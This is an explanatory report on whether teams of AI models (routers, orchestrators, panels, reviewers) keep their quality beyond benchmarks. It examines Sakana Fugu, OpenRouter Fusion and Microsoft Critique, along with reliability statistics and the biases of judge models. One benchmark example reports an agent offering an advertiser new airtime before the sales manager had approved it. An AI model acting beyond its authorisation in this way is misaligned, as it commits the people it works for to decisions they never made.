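# Do Teams of AI Models Produce Work That Holds Up Outside Benchmarks and Launch Demonstrations?

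## What an AI team is and what it means for its quality to hold up

An AI team is two or more AI models that work on one task by dividing it, checking one another or merging their answers. Companies now sell such teams as products and announce them with high scores on standard tests. One example is Sakana Fugu, a model trained to direct other companies' models. These scores do not by themselves show whether the quality lasts in ordinary use.

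The models in this report are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and their makers usually charge by the token. An agent is a language model that works in steps. It runs a command or a web search, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it judges the task finished. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together. The same is true of a team, whose harness also controls what information each model receives.

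### Five common designs

Routing hardly looks like teamwork, because only one model works on each request. A router reads the request and picks that model from a list, usually to save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The design's value therefore depends entirely on how well the router chooses.

An orchestrator is a model that plans the work, writes a brief for each part, hands the parts to other models (the workers) and assembles what they return. In the code review example in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), separate workers look at security, test coverage, style and architecture, and the orchestrator writes a single review. The workers share information only through the orchestrator. If the security worker finds a flaw that changes the architecture worker's analysis, the architecture worker receives that finding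 only if the orchestrator notices the connection.

In a panel, several models answer the same question separately. A judge, a model that compares or grades other models' outputs, then picks the best answer or passes its verdict to a model that merges the answers. If the answers are short enough to count, a majority vote can replace the judge.

In a drafter-reviewer team, one model writes a draft and another checks it against stated criteria. The reviewer accepts the draft or returns it with objections, and this repeats until the reviewer accepts a draft or the harness stops the loop. How well this works depends mostly on the criteria. According to Anthropic, a reviewer told only to check that the output is good will approve whatever it gets.

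Debate lets the models see one another's answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) followed the usual protocol, in which each agent first answers alone. In every later round, each agent reads the others' latest answers and keeps or revises its own. After the last round, a majority vote decides the final answer.

Voting does not require a team, though. In self-consistency, one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is taken. This works when the wrong answers vary and the right one recurs. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites the paper that introduced the method, which reported a gain of 17.9 percentage points on grade-school mathematics problems. That makes it hard for more elaborate designs to outperform. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate among small open models beat a single answer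 but not self-consistency with the same number of answers.

### Why a team might do better, and what it costs

Models have different strengths, so a team could use a router to send each question to a model that will answer it correctly. In a comparison reported in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model averaged 68.0% and the best real routers reached about 72%. A perfect router, which finds a correct answer whenever any model has one, would have reached 91.6%. Real routers have to choose before anyone knows which model is right, and the wording of a question is little help in predicting that. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. None did better than picking at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost.

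*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an exact limit on how well a team can do by choosing one member's answer, even if it always chooses perfectly. If β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong, the team can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. This limit applies to routers and majority votes, but not to teams that build a new answer out of parts.

Voting might also make a team more accurate than its members if their errors are independent. If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and adding more such voters raises the figure further. In practice, models' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The standard formula for the effective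 number of independent votes among k voters is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.39, it gives 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

Voting can even make a team less accurate than its strongest member, because weaker members can outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best of them alone scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a team of the strongest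 models is not necessarily diverse. Choosing members for diversity helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected that way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, by at most 4.3 per 100 questions. Any vote also requires a full answer from every voter.

The most practical reason to use a team is probably that each model has its own working memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its answers can get worse as irrelevant material accumulates. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that has to look up an order history while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's context, but a separate worker can read the history and return only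 the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

But the worker has to guess what matters, and whatever it leaves out is lost. Any handoff of a task or partial result from one agent to another can lose information. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents working at the same time may also overwrite each other's files or act on outdated information. In Anthropic's tests, teams typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Although Anthropic sells tokens, it advises customers to start with one agent.

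### Four requirements

A team's quality holds up only if people with no stake in the product find the same advantage when they run it as sold. This check matters because evaluations can make agents look more accurate than they are. *AI Agents That Matter*, an earlier critique of agent testing, documents errors that did this in evaluations on two well-known benchmarks.

The team's advantage also has to hold when a single agent can use the same number of tokens. If a team uses five times as many tokens as a single agent, a fair comparison lets the single agent use that many too, either to work longer or to make several attempts and take a vote.

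The tasks also have to change, because developers tune a system on the tasks they have, which tend to be short and clearly specified. Errors accumulate over longer tasks. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of going right and no later step repairs a mistake, the whole process goes right only 82% of the time. A team adds handoffs, which are further steps that can go wrong, but a reviewer may catch some of the errors, so the effect of a team on long tasks is hard to predict.

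Finally, the team has to succeed again when it gets the same task again.

A benchmark score usually leaves most of this open. It often comes from the seller, who also chose the harness, and it is an average that may not show what the answers cost. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, the software engineer Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) complains that most of the popular benchmarks were built for single agents, and that their scores do not show how many tokens a team used, how much of its work was redundant or what happened when one agent got stuck. He gives the example of ChatDev and MetaGPT, two early systems for writing software, whose papers report contradictory results with no standard way to resolve them.

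A launch demonstration is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the team can succeed on a task the seller chose. If a team succeeds one time in ten, the seller can record twenty attempts and show only a successful one. *AgentWorld* (2026) lists declaring an agent ready after a single successful run among the common mistakes in agent testing.

### Three measures of success

A language model's results can vary from run to run, so "it can do the task" may mean several things. Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds at a particular task on any one attempt, and assume attempts are independent. Three measures follow, shown here for p = 0.8 and five attempts.

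| Measure | Usual notation | Formula for one task | p = 0.8, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | pass@1 | p | 80% |
| Success at least once in k attempts | pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 99.97% |
| Success on all k attempts | pass^k | p^k | 33% |

The same agent can look almost perfect to a programmer who can run tests and discard bad attempts, yet fail two times in three for a business that needs five good results in a row. The consistency rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent solves on every attempt.

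Testers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs, and the consistency rate is easy to misjudge. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the standard estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to pick k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. *AgentWorld* applies this to an agent with eight successes in ten and gets a 2.2% chance of eight in a row. An agent whose true success rate is 80% would manage it 17% of the time. With nine successes in ten, the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, notes that the estimate also assumes independent attempts and a fixed setup. Attempts are not independent if the agent remembers the previous one.

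A more common mistake is to put a benchmark's average into the formulas. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows why this fails with a small example. An agent faces one task three-quarters of the time and another the rest of the time. It succeeds at the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, so its average success rate is 35%. Using that average for five attempts at the same task gives a 0.5% chance that all five succeed and an 88% chance that at least one does. Calculating these chances for each task separately and then taking their weighted average gives 8% and 75%.

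An agent that averages 80% on a benchmark may solve anywhere from 33% to 80% of the tasks in all five attempts. The rate is 33% if the agent has the same 80% chance on every task, and 80% if it always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the others. Other mixtures of easy and hard tasks fall between these rates.

Real agents lie in between. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, the model would succeed all 20 times on about one task in 3,500. It actually did so on 47.5% of tasks. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded on 51.7% of attempts but failed all 20 attempts on about a tenth of the tasks. Retrying does little for tasks like those,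 and a buyer would want to know which ones they are.

On other tasks, the same agent succeeds in some runs and fails in others. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed single agents in simulated workplaces. The best one, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, passed 68.2% of the time on a single run. Over three runs, it solved 84.0% of tasks at least once and 50.0% in all three. On one task, it played a television programming director whose schedule change displaced an advertiser's show. It passed every check in one run, but in the other two it offered the advertiser new airtime before the sales manager had approved it.

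Repeating the same tasks cannot make up for having few of them. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each and got an average of 48%. The standard error was 2.5 points when all 400 runs were treated as independent, but 7.3 points after allowing for there being only 20 tasks.

### When a model does the grading

All these measures require a way to tell success from failure. Sometimes a program can check, for example by running the software's tests or looking for the reservation in the database. No such check exists for a research report or a letter to a client, and expert readers are slow and expensive. Testers therefore often use a judge model, which receives the task, the output and usually a list of criteria, and returns a score or picks the better of two outputs.

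*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that judges are biased by the order and length of answers and favor their own outputs. Judges also miss failures. When Barres and colleagues had five models grade workplace runs without the list of checks for each task, four missed more than half of the failed runs. Anthropic recommends calibrating judges against human experts, and a score from an uncalibrated judge deserves less trust than one from a program that inspects the result.

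This weakness affects AI teams in two places, because many teams include a judge and testers then use another to grade the output. A panel that makes five independent attempts at the task with an 80% success rate will almost always produce at least one good answer. If its judge cannot recognize that answer and in effect picks at random, the panel is right 80% of the time, the same as a single attempt, but costs five times as much.

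## Sakana Fugu, a model trained to direct other companies' models

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, launched Fugu in June 2026. Customers send a request to one address and get one answer back, as they would with a single model. An orchestrator, a language model that Sakana AI trained to delegate, passes the work to models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sakana AI trained its orchestrators on the results of their choices, an approach known as learned orchestration, whereas in many AI teams a programmer decides in advance which model does what.

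Sakana Fugu comes in two versions. Fugu picks one worker at a time and suits everyday use. Fugu-Ultra combines several workers on one request, which takes longer, and Sakana AI recommends it for the hardest problems. At launch, the workers included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, but not Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which the public could not use at the time. In its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI still presented Fugu-Ultra as equal to those two models, and as protection for customers who might lose access to a single provider.

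### How Fugu picks a worker

Fugu is a router that chooses a model again at every turn of a task. In programming work, a turn may be a single command and its output, so one model can start a job and another can take over when something goes wrong.

Fugu's design comes from an earlier research system that Xu, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI described in *TRINITY* (2025). In that system, a small coordinator picks both a model and a role at each turn. A Thinker plans or criticizes, a Worker carries out part of the task, and a Verifier checks the solution so far. The process ends when a Verifier accepts it. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the company dropped the roles from Fugu to save time, so every model that Fugu picks acts as a worker.

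Choosing a worker takes very little computation. A language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which it normally predicts the next token. Sakana AI added a small output layer that reads the hidden state and produces a score for each worker, and these scores determine which worker gets the request. Fugu writes no text before passing the request on, so a customer waits about as long as for a direct call to the worker.

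Training had two stages. For the first, Sakana AI gathered a large set of questions with known answers and had every worker attempt each question several times. Let r_j be worker j's average score on a question, which is its success rate if answers are simply right or wrong. The training target is then a probability for each worker:

p_j = exp(r_j / τ) / Σ exp(r_i / τ)

The sum runs over all the workers, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the target favors the best one. Suppose three workers succeed on 90%, 80% and 20% of their attempts. With τ = 0.1, their target probabilities are 73%, 27% and less than 0.1%. Training moves Fugu's probabilities toward these targets. A label that named only the best worker would not record that the second was nearly as good.

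However, single questions do not show how a worker model behaves during a long job. Some models plan well but are unreliable when they edit files or use tools. So for the second stage, Sakana AI built complete tasks from sessions in coding programs such as Claude Code and Codex, and scored only whether the whole task succeeded. That score does not show which choice caused a failure, so the company had no correct choices for the model to copy and used evolutionary search instead. This method makes many slightly altered copies of the trained parameters, has each copy direct real tasks, and blends the most successful copies into the starting point for the next round.

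Because Fugu chooses a model at every turn, it can base its choice on error messages and failed attempts as well as the wording of the question. In one example from the technical report, GPT-5.5 prepared a merge of two versions of a program. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Opus 4.8, which found the correct solution.

### How Fugu-Ultra plans a team's work

Fugu-Ultra writes a plan in ordinary language before any worker starts. The method comes from *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), in which Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI trained a model to direct larger and more capable ones. Sakana AI trained Fugu-Ultra to write plans, or workflows, of up to five steps. Each step contains a subtask, the number of the worker assigned to it and an access list of the earlier answers that worker may read. The answer from the last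 step goes to the customer.

The access lists determine what kind of team it is. Two workers with empty lists and a third that can read both their answers form a small panel. Fugu-Ultra chose this arrangement for a trivia question about the computer game Heroes of Might & Magic III. GPT-5.5 and Gemini answered separately and made different mistakes, and a second copy of Gemini combined the correct parts. If each worker can read the previous worker's answer, the team is a chain, which can include a reviewer. On a task that required a server for software packages, GPT-5.5 built the server and checked that it could be reached. Opus 4.8 then found that the check had succeeded only because an old server was still running.

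Sakana AI trained Fugu-Ultra by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the successful choices more likely. A workflow earned 0 if the software could not read it, 0.5 if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. For each question, the training method takes several workflows, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Four workflows with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would get about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training would make the first more likely and the last less likely.

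Apart from the limit on steps, nothing in this reward trains Fugu-Ultra to keep costs down. If four workflows all reach the right answer, none gains an advantage over the others, even if one used a single worker and another used five.

Research outside Sakana AI supports the general idea that models can learn to write whole workflows, though it isn't evidence for Fugu-Ultra's results. In *AgentOrch* (2026), five models trained on 3,000 tasks with complete reference workflows all improved at planning new ones. The average gain was 12.2 percentage points, counting the better of two training methods for each model. Imitating the reference workflows helped every model, but further training with reinforcement learning helped only some.

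### Why the workers cannot see everything

Fugu-Ultra's workers can run commands and use other tools, which creates a problem that Sakana AI calls orchestration collapse. If every worker sees all the earlier actions, the later workers follow the first one's approach instead of trying their own.

Sakana AI addresses this by isolating the workers from one another. Within a workflow, each worker receives its own commands and their results, plus the answers on its access list. The software records which worker issued each command so that it can return the output to that worker. When another customer message starts a new workflow, the workers in it can read the tool use from earlier workflows, so they don't have to find the same files again.

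A software repair in the technical report shows how a fresh start can help. Opus 4.8 traced a login error through the server's code without finding the cause. Fugu-Ultra then asked GPT-5.5 to examine the problem from the beginning, and GPT-5.5 found the fault in the program on the user's side. But isolation can also keep a useful discovery from a worker. Sakana AI reports no test with the isolation switched off, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

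### Results on eleven benchmarks

The most useful comparison is between Fugu and the best model in its pool on each benchmark, since a customer could use that model directly. The table gives the scores Sakana AI published in June. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis are companies that test models.

| Benchmark and subject | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best model in the pool | Source of the pool's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
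| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | Providers |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | Providers or public leaderboard |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1) | Vals AI |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) | Sakana AI's own runs |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | Providers or Artificial Analysis |
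| CharXiv Reasoning, scientific charts | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) | Sakana AI for Opus 4.8, otherwise providers |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1) | Providers |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1) | Artificial Analysis |
| τ³ Banking, simulated bank customers | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5) | Public leaderboard |
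| Long Context Reasoning, long documents | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) | Artificial Analysis |
| MRCRv2, retrieval from long texts | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | Providers |

Fugu-Ultra beats the best model in its pool on seven benchmarks, ties on one and loses on three. Its average lead is 1.5 points. Its largest leads, about four to five points, are in programming. Its 0.2-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam amounts to five of 2,500 questions, which is well within the range of chance.

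The smaller version, Fugu, is less dependable. It also wins on seven benchmarks, but it trails GPT-5.5 by 8.2 points on MRCRv2 and scores 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.8 scores 69.2. Based on the SWE-Bench Pro scores, a customer who wanted software repaired would have done better to call Opus 4.8 directly.

This standard is strict because no single model is best at everything. Fugu-Ultra matches or beats Opus 4.8 on all eleven benchmarks, and its scores are 4.2 points higher on average. It therefore offers more to a customer who wants one model for all their work than to one who already knows which model suits each job.

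The comparison also depends on where the scores came from. Sakana AI stated in the launch announcement that the model providers had reported all scores other than Fugu's, but according to the technical report's appendix, the providers supplied all the pool's scores on only three of the eleven benchmarks. On the other eight, at least some scores came from leaderboards, outside testers or Sakana AI itself.

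The harnesses also varied. Sakana AI ran its own models with deliberately simple harnesses, Mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench. It used providers' Terminal-Bench scores from Terminus 2 where those existed, but took their SWE-Bench Pro scores as published. If the providers used more elaborate harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro, the comparison may understate what Fugu-Ultra can do.

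The SciCode comparison may favor Fugu. Sakana AI updated several software packages because the old versions made some correct solutions fail, then compared its results with scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. It does not say whether those scores came from tests with the same updates. On τ³ Banking, Sakana AI counted a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, and Fugu-Ultra still solved only about a fifth of the tasks.

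An earlier table shows how much such details can matter. Sakana AI's April 2026 announcement of the test version, *Sakana Fugu*, gave Gemini 3.1 a score of 48.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. The June table gave it 54.2, a difference of 5.8 points, which is larger than Fugu-Ultra's lead on the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, Fugu-Ultra scored 93.2 in both tables, but its lead over the best model in the pool grew from 0.8 points to 4.7 because the pool's best score fell from 92.4 to 88.5. The score fell even though newer versions of Claude and GPT had joined the pool, so the drop more likely reflects a change in how the scores were obtained than a decline in the models.

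LiveCodeBench Pro is probably the fairest comparison, because Sakana AI ran all the models in the pool itself. Fugu-Ultra led by 2.4 points, and Fugu trailed by 0.6. Sakana AI published one score per benchmark and did not report the variation between runs or the number of tokens used, so readers can't tell from the table whether a single model would do as well with the same budget.

### Sakana AI's own demonstrations

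Sakana AI argues that Fugu's value is clearest in long, messy work, and says in its launch announcement that Fugu models "consistently outperform" the single models in six demonstrations. The most substantial is AutoResearch, in which an agent repeatedly changes the training program of a small language model and keeps the changes that help. The score measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better. Each system ran 123 experiments over about 14 hours, and Sakana AI repeated the whole process three times.

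Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 ± 0.0019, and the next system, which the company calls Model C, averaged 0.9781 ± 0.0011. The ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs. The gap between the averages is 0.0007, about half its standard error of √((0.0019² + 0.0011²) / 3), or about 0.0013. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in roughly six comparisons out of ten.

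Fugu-Ultra clearly leads the weakest of the three single models, by more than three standard errors. But Sakana AI's own figures do not support its conclusion that Fugu-Ultra improved consistency, because two of the three single models varied less between runs than Fugu-Ultra did.

In another demonstration, each system wrote a program to work out the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered across the page. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with an expert. Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.776 over 25 pages, the best single model 0.642 and Fugu 0.473. Fugu-Ultra's lead was larger here than in AutoResearch. However, the systems used the expert's answers to improve their programs, and Sakana AI doesn't mention using separate pages for the final test.

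Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu*, shows only one of these letters. Fugu-Ultra scored 0.80 on it, and both single models scored about 0.24. The page doesn't include the stronger single model's average over the full set, which was 0.642.

In a third demonstration, each system had one attempt to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. The programs from Fugu, Fugu-Ultra and one single model solved all 300 test cubes, while the other two systems' programs crashed. Fugu-Ultra's solutions averaged 19.72 moves, and the successful single model's averaged 19.76. The 300 cubes are a good test of each program, but one program per system is too few to show how often each system would write a working one.

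The other demonstrations provide weaker evidence. Sakana AI selected four chess games that Fugu won, and says they do not represent a win rate. It judged designs for a camera iris by eye. In a trading simulation, Fugu-Ultra earned an average of 19.4% over five runs while the single models earned less than 15%, but all the runs used the same share over the same 50 weeks.

### What the first users found

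Nearly 500 people tried Fugu before its launch, and Sakana AI published praise from several of them without naming them. One software engineer wrote that Fugu-Ultra found more than twenty problems in code where other tools found about three, but did not say how many of them were real. A researcher quoted on the product page said that a survey of patents and papers took a few hours instead of three or four days.

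The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) reports that independent users were less enthusiastic in the first days after the launch. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow." His usual coding tests took 30 minutes, and he found the results fine but not as good as Fable's. Another user used up a five-hour allowance on one prompt, and the resulting game needed seven or eight rounds of corrections before it ran. Hamel Husain, a machine learning engineer, found Fugu good at reviewing code but weaker at building user interfaces.

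Mark Santos asked Fugu-Ultra, which uses a team of models, and Opus 4.8, a single model, to build a copy of the mobile game Crossy Road. Fugu-Ultra finished in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85. Santos preferred the game from Opus 4.8. Fugu-Ultra's design would suggest the opposite result, with the team taking longer and costing more but producing the better game.

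Neither group provides strong evidence. Sakana AI chose which beta users to quote. The independent users tried a few tasks of their own, knew which system they were using and judged the results by taste. Some of the delays may have come from heavy demand at launch. Both groups agree that Fugu is useful for code review. The complaints about visual programs concern work that none of the eleven benchmarks tests directly.

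### Versions since June

Sakana AI released version 1.1 of Fugu-Ultra in July. *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that it improved on every benchmark the company tracks, by up to 7.9 points. The company had also added newer models to the pool Fugu-Ultra directs, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better orchestration and how much from better models.

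Two more versions followed on September 11. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) describes Fugu Max as cheaper and drawing on a larger pool of models, including many open ones that anyone can download. Fugu Max costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Sakana AI reports that it had the best score on six benchmarks, and the company's charts compare it with similarly priced models.

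Sakana AI reports that Fugu-Ultra v2 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks. One of the five is SWEFish, an internal benchmark based on the company's own programming work, on which Fugu Max also came first. Outsiders cannot check results on a private test, and a company's product is most likely to suit the company's own tasks. Without SWEFish, Fugu-Ultra v2 leads or ties on four of seven benchmarks.

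Its largest reported lead is on Chartography, a test of reading charts and other visual data, where it scored 48.3 against 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5. A gap that large would matter if outside testers could reproduce it. Sakana does not explain in the announcement how it obtained the other models' scores, and it links only to the June technical report. The June table included none of the five benchmarks on which v2 came first, so these results do not show whether the earlier leads lasted.

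Sakana AI says that the pool of Fugu-Ultra v2 does not include Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, but it does not provide a full list of the models in the pool. It also keeps secret which models Fugu selects for each request. According to *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Sakana has not disclosed the training data or the size of the orchestrators either.

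As of early December 2026, no independent evaluation of any Fugu version appears to have been published beyond informal user tests. Sakana AI reports the tokens and cost of each request, so despite the secrecy, a tester could compare Fugu-Ultra with a single model on the same tasks at the same cost. Fugu would allow a more precise test, because customers can remove models from its pool and see whether the results get worse.

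## Panels of models writing research reports

Sakana Fugu decides for each request which models to use. Two other products launched in 2026 follow a fixed procedure, and their makers tested both on the same benchmark of research reports. OpenRouter, which sells access to many makers' models through one account, launched Fusion, a panel, and Microsoft launched Critique, a drafter-reviewer team. Research reports seem well suited to teams because they contain many separate facts, and one model may find a source that another missed. Both companies used a judge model to grade the reports.

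### How Fusion and Critique work

Brian Thomas describes Fusion's three stages in OpenRouter's launch post, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*. The models on the panel each search the web and write a full answer at the same time. A judge reads the answers and lists where they agree, where they contradict each other, what only one of them found and what they all missed. The model that the customer called then writes the final answer from this analysis. Customers can request a panel every time. They can also let their model decide when a question needs one, according to OpenRouter's documentation page, *Fusion*. OpenRouter charges for every panel member and the judge, and an answer often takes two to three times as long as a normal one.

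Critique is part of Researcher, the report-writing agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. GPT writes the report and Claude reviews it, according to Microsoft's support page *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. The March announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), says the reviewer checks for reliable sources, a complete answer to the request and a precise citation for every key claim. The reviewer then produces an improved report itself instead of sending the draft back to GPT.

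Microsoft launched a second feature, Council, at the same time. A model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a complete report, and a judge summarizes where the two agree and differ. The reader gets both reports and has to settle the disagreements. Microsoft published no scores for Council.

### The DRACO benchmark

Perplexity, an AI search company, built the benchmark from its own users' requests. According to *DRACO* (2026), the company sampled 1,000 difficult requests from September and October 2025, judging difficulty by users' negative reactions to the answers. A language model removed personal details, made the requests more specific and filtered out those that were too easy or subjective. Perplexity then chose 100 tasks in ten domains, including finance, law, medicine and product comparison. One rewritten request was for information on industrial automation in Saudi Arabia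 from 2015 to 2025, including market figures, named contracts won by Siemens and ABB, and advice for a sales representative.

Each task has its own list of grading criteria, or rubric. Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write the rubrics using a language model. If Perplexity's own research agent scored above 90% on a task, the rubric went back for revision, which happened for about 45% of tasks.

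A rubric has 39.3 criteria on average. About half concern facts that the report must state correctly, and the rest concern depth, presentation and citations. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes an error. Most penalties outside medicine are between 10 and 25 points, but dangerous medical advice can cost 500. A judge model decides whether the report meets each criterion, and the score is

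(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights),

with a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100%. Suppose the positive weights add up to 200. A report that earns 130 of those points and makes one error with a penalty of 25 scores (130 − 25) / 200, or 52.5%.

### The launch results

OpenRouter published these scores in June. Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel.

| Models | DRACO score (%) |
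|---|---|
| Fable 5 + GPT-5.5 | 69.0 |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | 67.6 |
| Opus 4.8 + Opus 4.8 | 65.5 |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3 |
| Budget panel: Gemini 3 Flash + Kimi K2.6 + DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 |

The best panel outscored Fable 5 by 3.7 points. The budget panel outscored GPT-5.5 by 4.7 points and cost half as much as Fable 5, although the panel's final writer, Opus 4.8, is not a budget model. Fable 5's content filters blocked seven tasks, so the two results that involve Fable 5 cover only 93 tasks and are not strictly comparable with the others. Thomas also cautions that Fusion does not replace Fable 5, which does best on long tasks of a kind DRACO lacks.

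Microsoft's headline figure was a 13.88% relative gain over a competing product, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score in the DRACO paper. The absolute gain was 7.0 points. Microsoft used GPT-5.2 as the judge. Perplexity's agent had scored 50.4 with that judge, so Critique must have scored about 57.4. That score is not comparable with Fusion's 69.0, because OpenRouter used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge.

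The two products also differ in their search tools and instructions, so the 13.88% does not show how much the reviewer contributed. Microsoft provides a better comparison, with Researcher running on a single model. Adding the reviewer raised the score for breadth and depth by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten domains. The reviewer probably helps, but less than half as much as the comparison with Perplexity suggests.

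### A second model or a second attempt

OpenRouter attributes Fusion's results to the diversity of the models, but its own test of Opus 4.8 fused with itself suggests that most of the gain doesn't depend on diversity. Two copies of Opus 4.8 answered each question separately, and Opus 4.8 merged the answers. The score rose from 58.8 to 65.5, a gain of 6.7 points. Replacing one copy with GPT-5.5 added only 2.1 points more, so fusing Opus 4.8 with itself achieved about three-quarters of the gain from pairing it with GPT-5.5.

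The remaining 2.1 points could easily be chance. OpenRouter published no margins of error, but Microsoft gave a standard error of 1.9 points for its result on the same 100 tasks. If OpenRouter's comparisons are about as uncertain, the 2.1-point gain from using a different model is roughly one standard error, while the gain from fusing Opus 4.8 with itself is more than three.

A third model added even less. In June, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the Opus and GPT pair raised the score by 0.7 points. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), which announced an earlier version in May, reports that Gemini lowered a similar pair's score by 0.1 points. In that test, Gemini raised the score on academic questions and lowered it on general knowledge, each by less than three points.

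Merging may not explain all of the 6.7 points either. OpenRouter limited the number of tool calls, such as web searches, in each run, so two copies of Opus 4.8 could presumably do about twice as much research as one. Thomas suspects that a single Opus 4.8 would have scored higher with a larger limit. It scored 80.4 in Anthropic's test, which allowed about a million tokens, according to Steel.dev, a site that collects DRACO results. But Anthropic also used a different judge, Opus 4.6, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the larger budget. Neither test compared the pair with a single Opus 4.8 that was allowed as many tool calls as the two copies combined.

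Microsoft has not published a test of Critique in which GPT reviews its own draft, so the published results cannot show whether the reviewer needs to be a different model.

### An open attempt to reproduce Fusion

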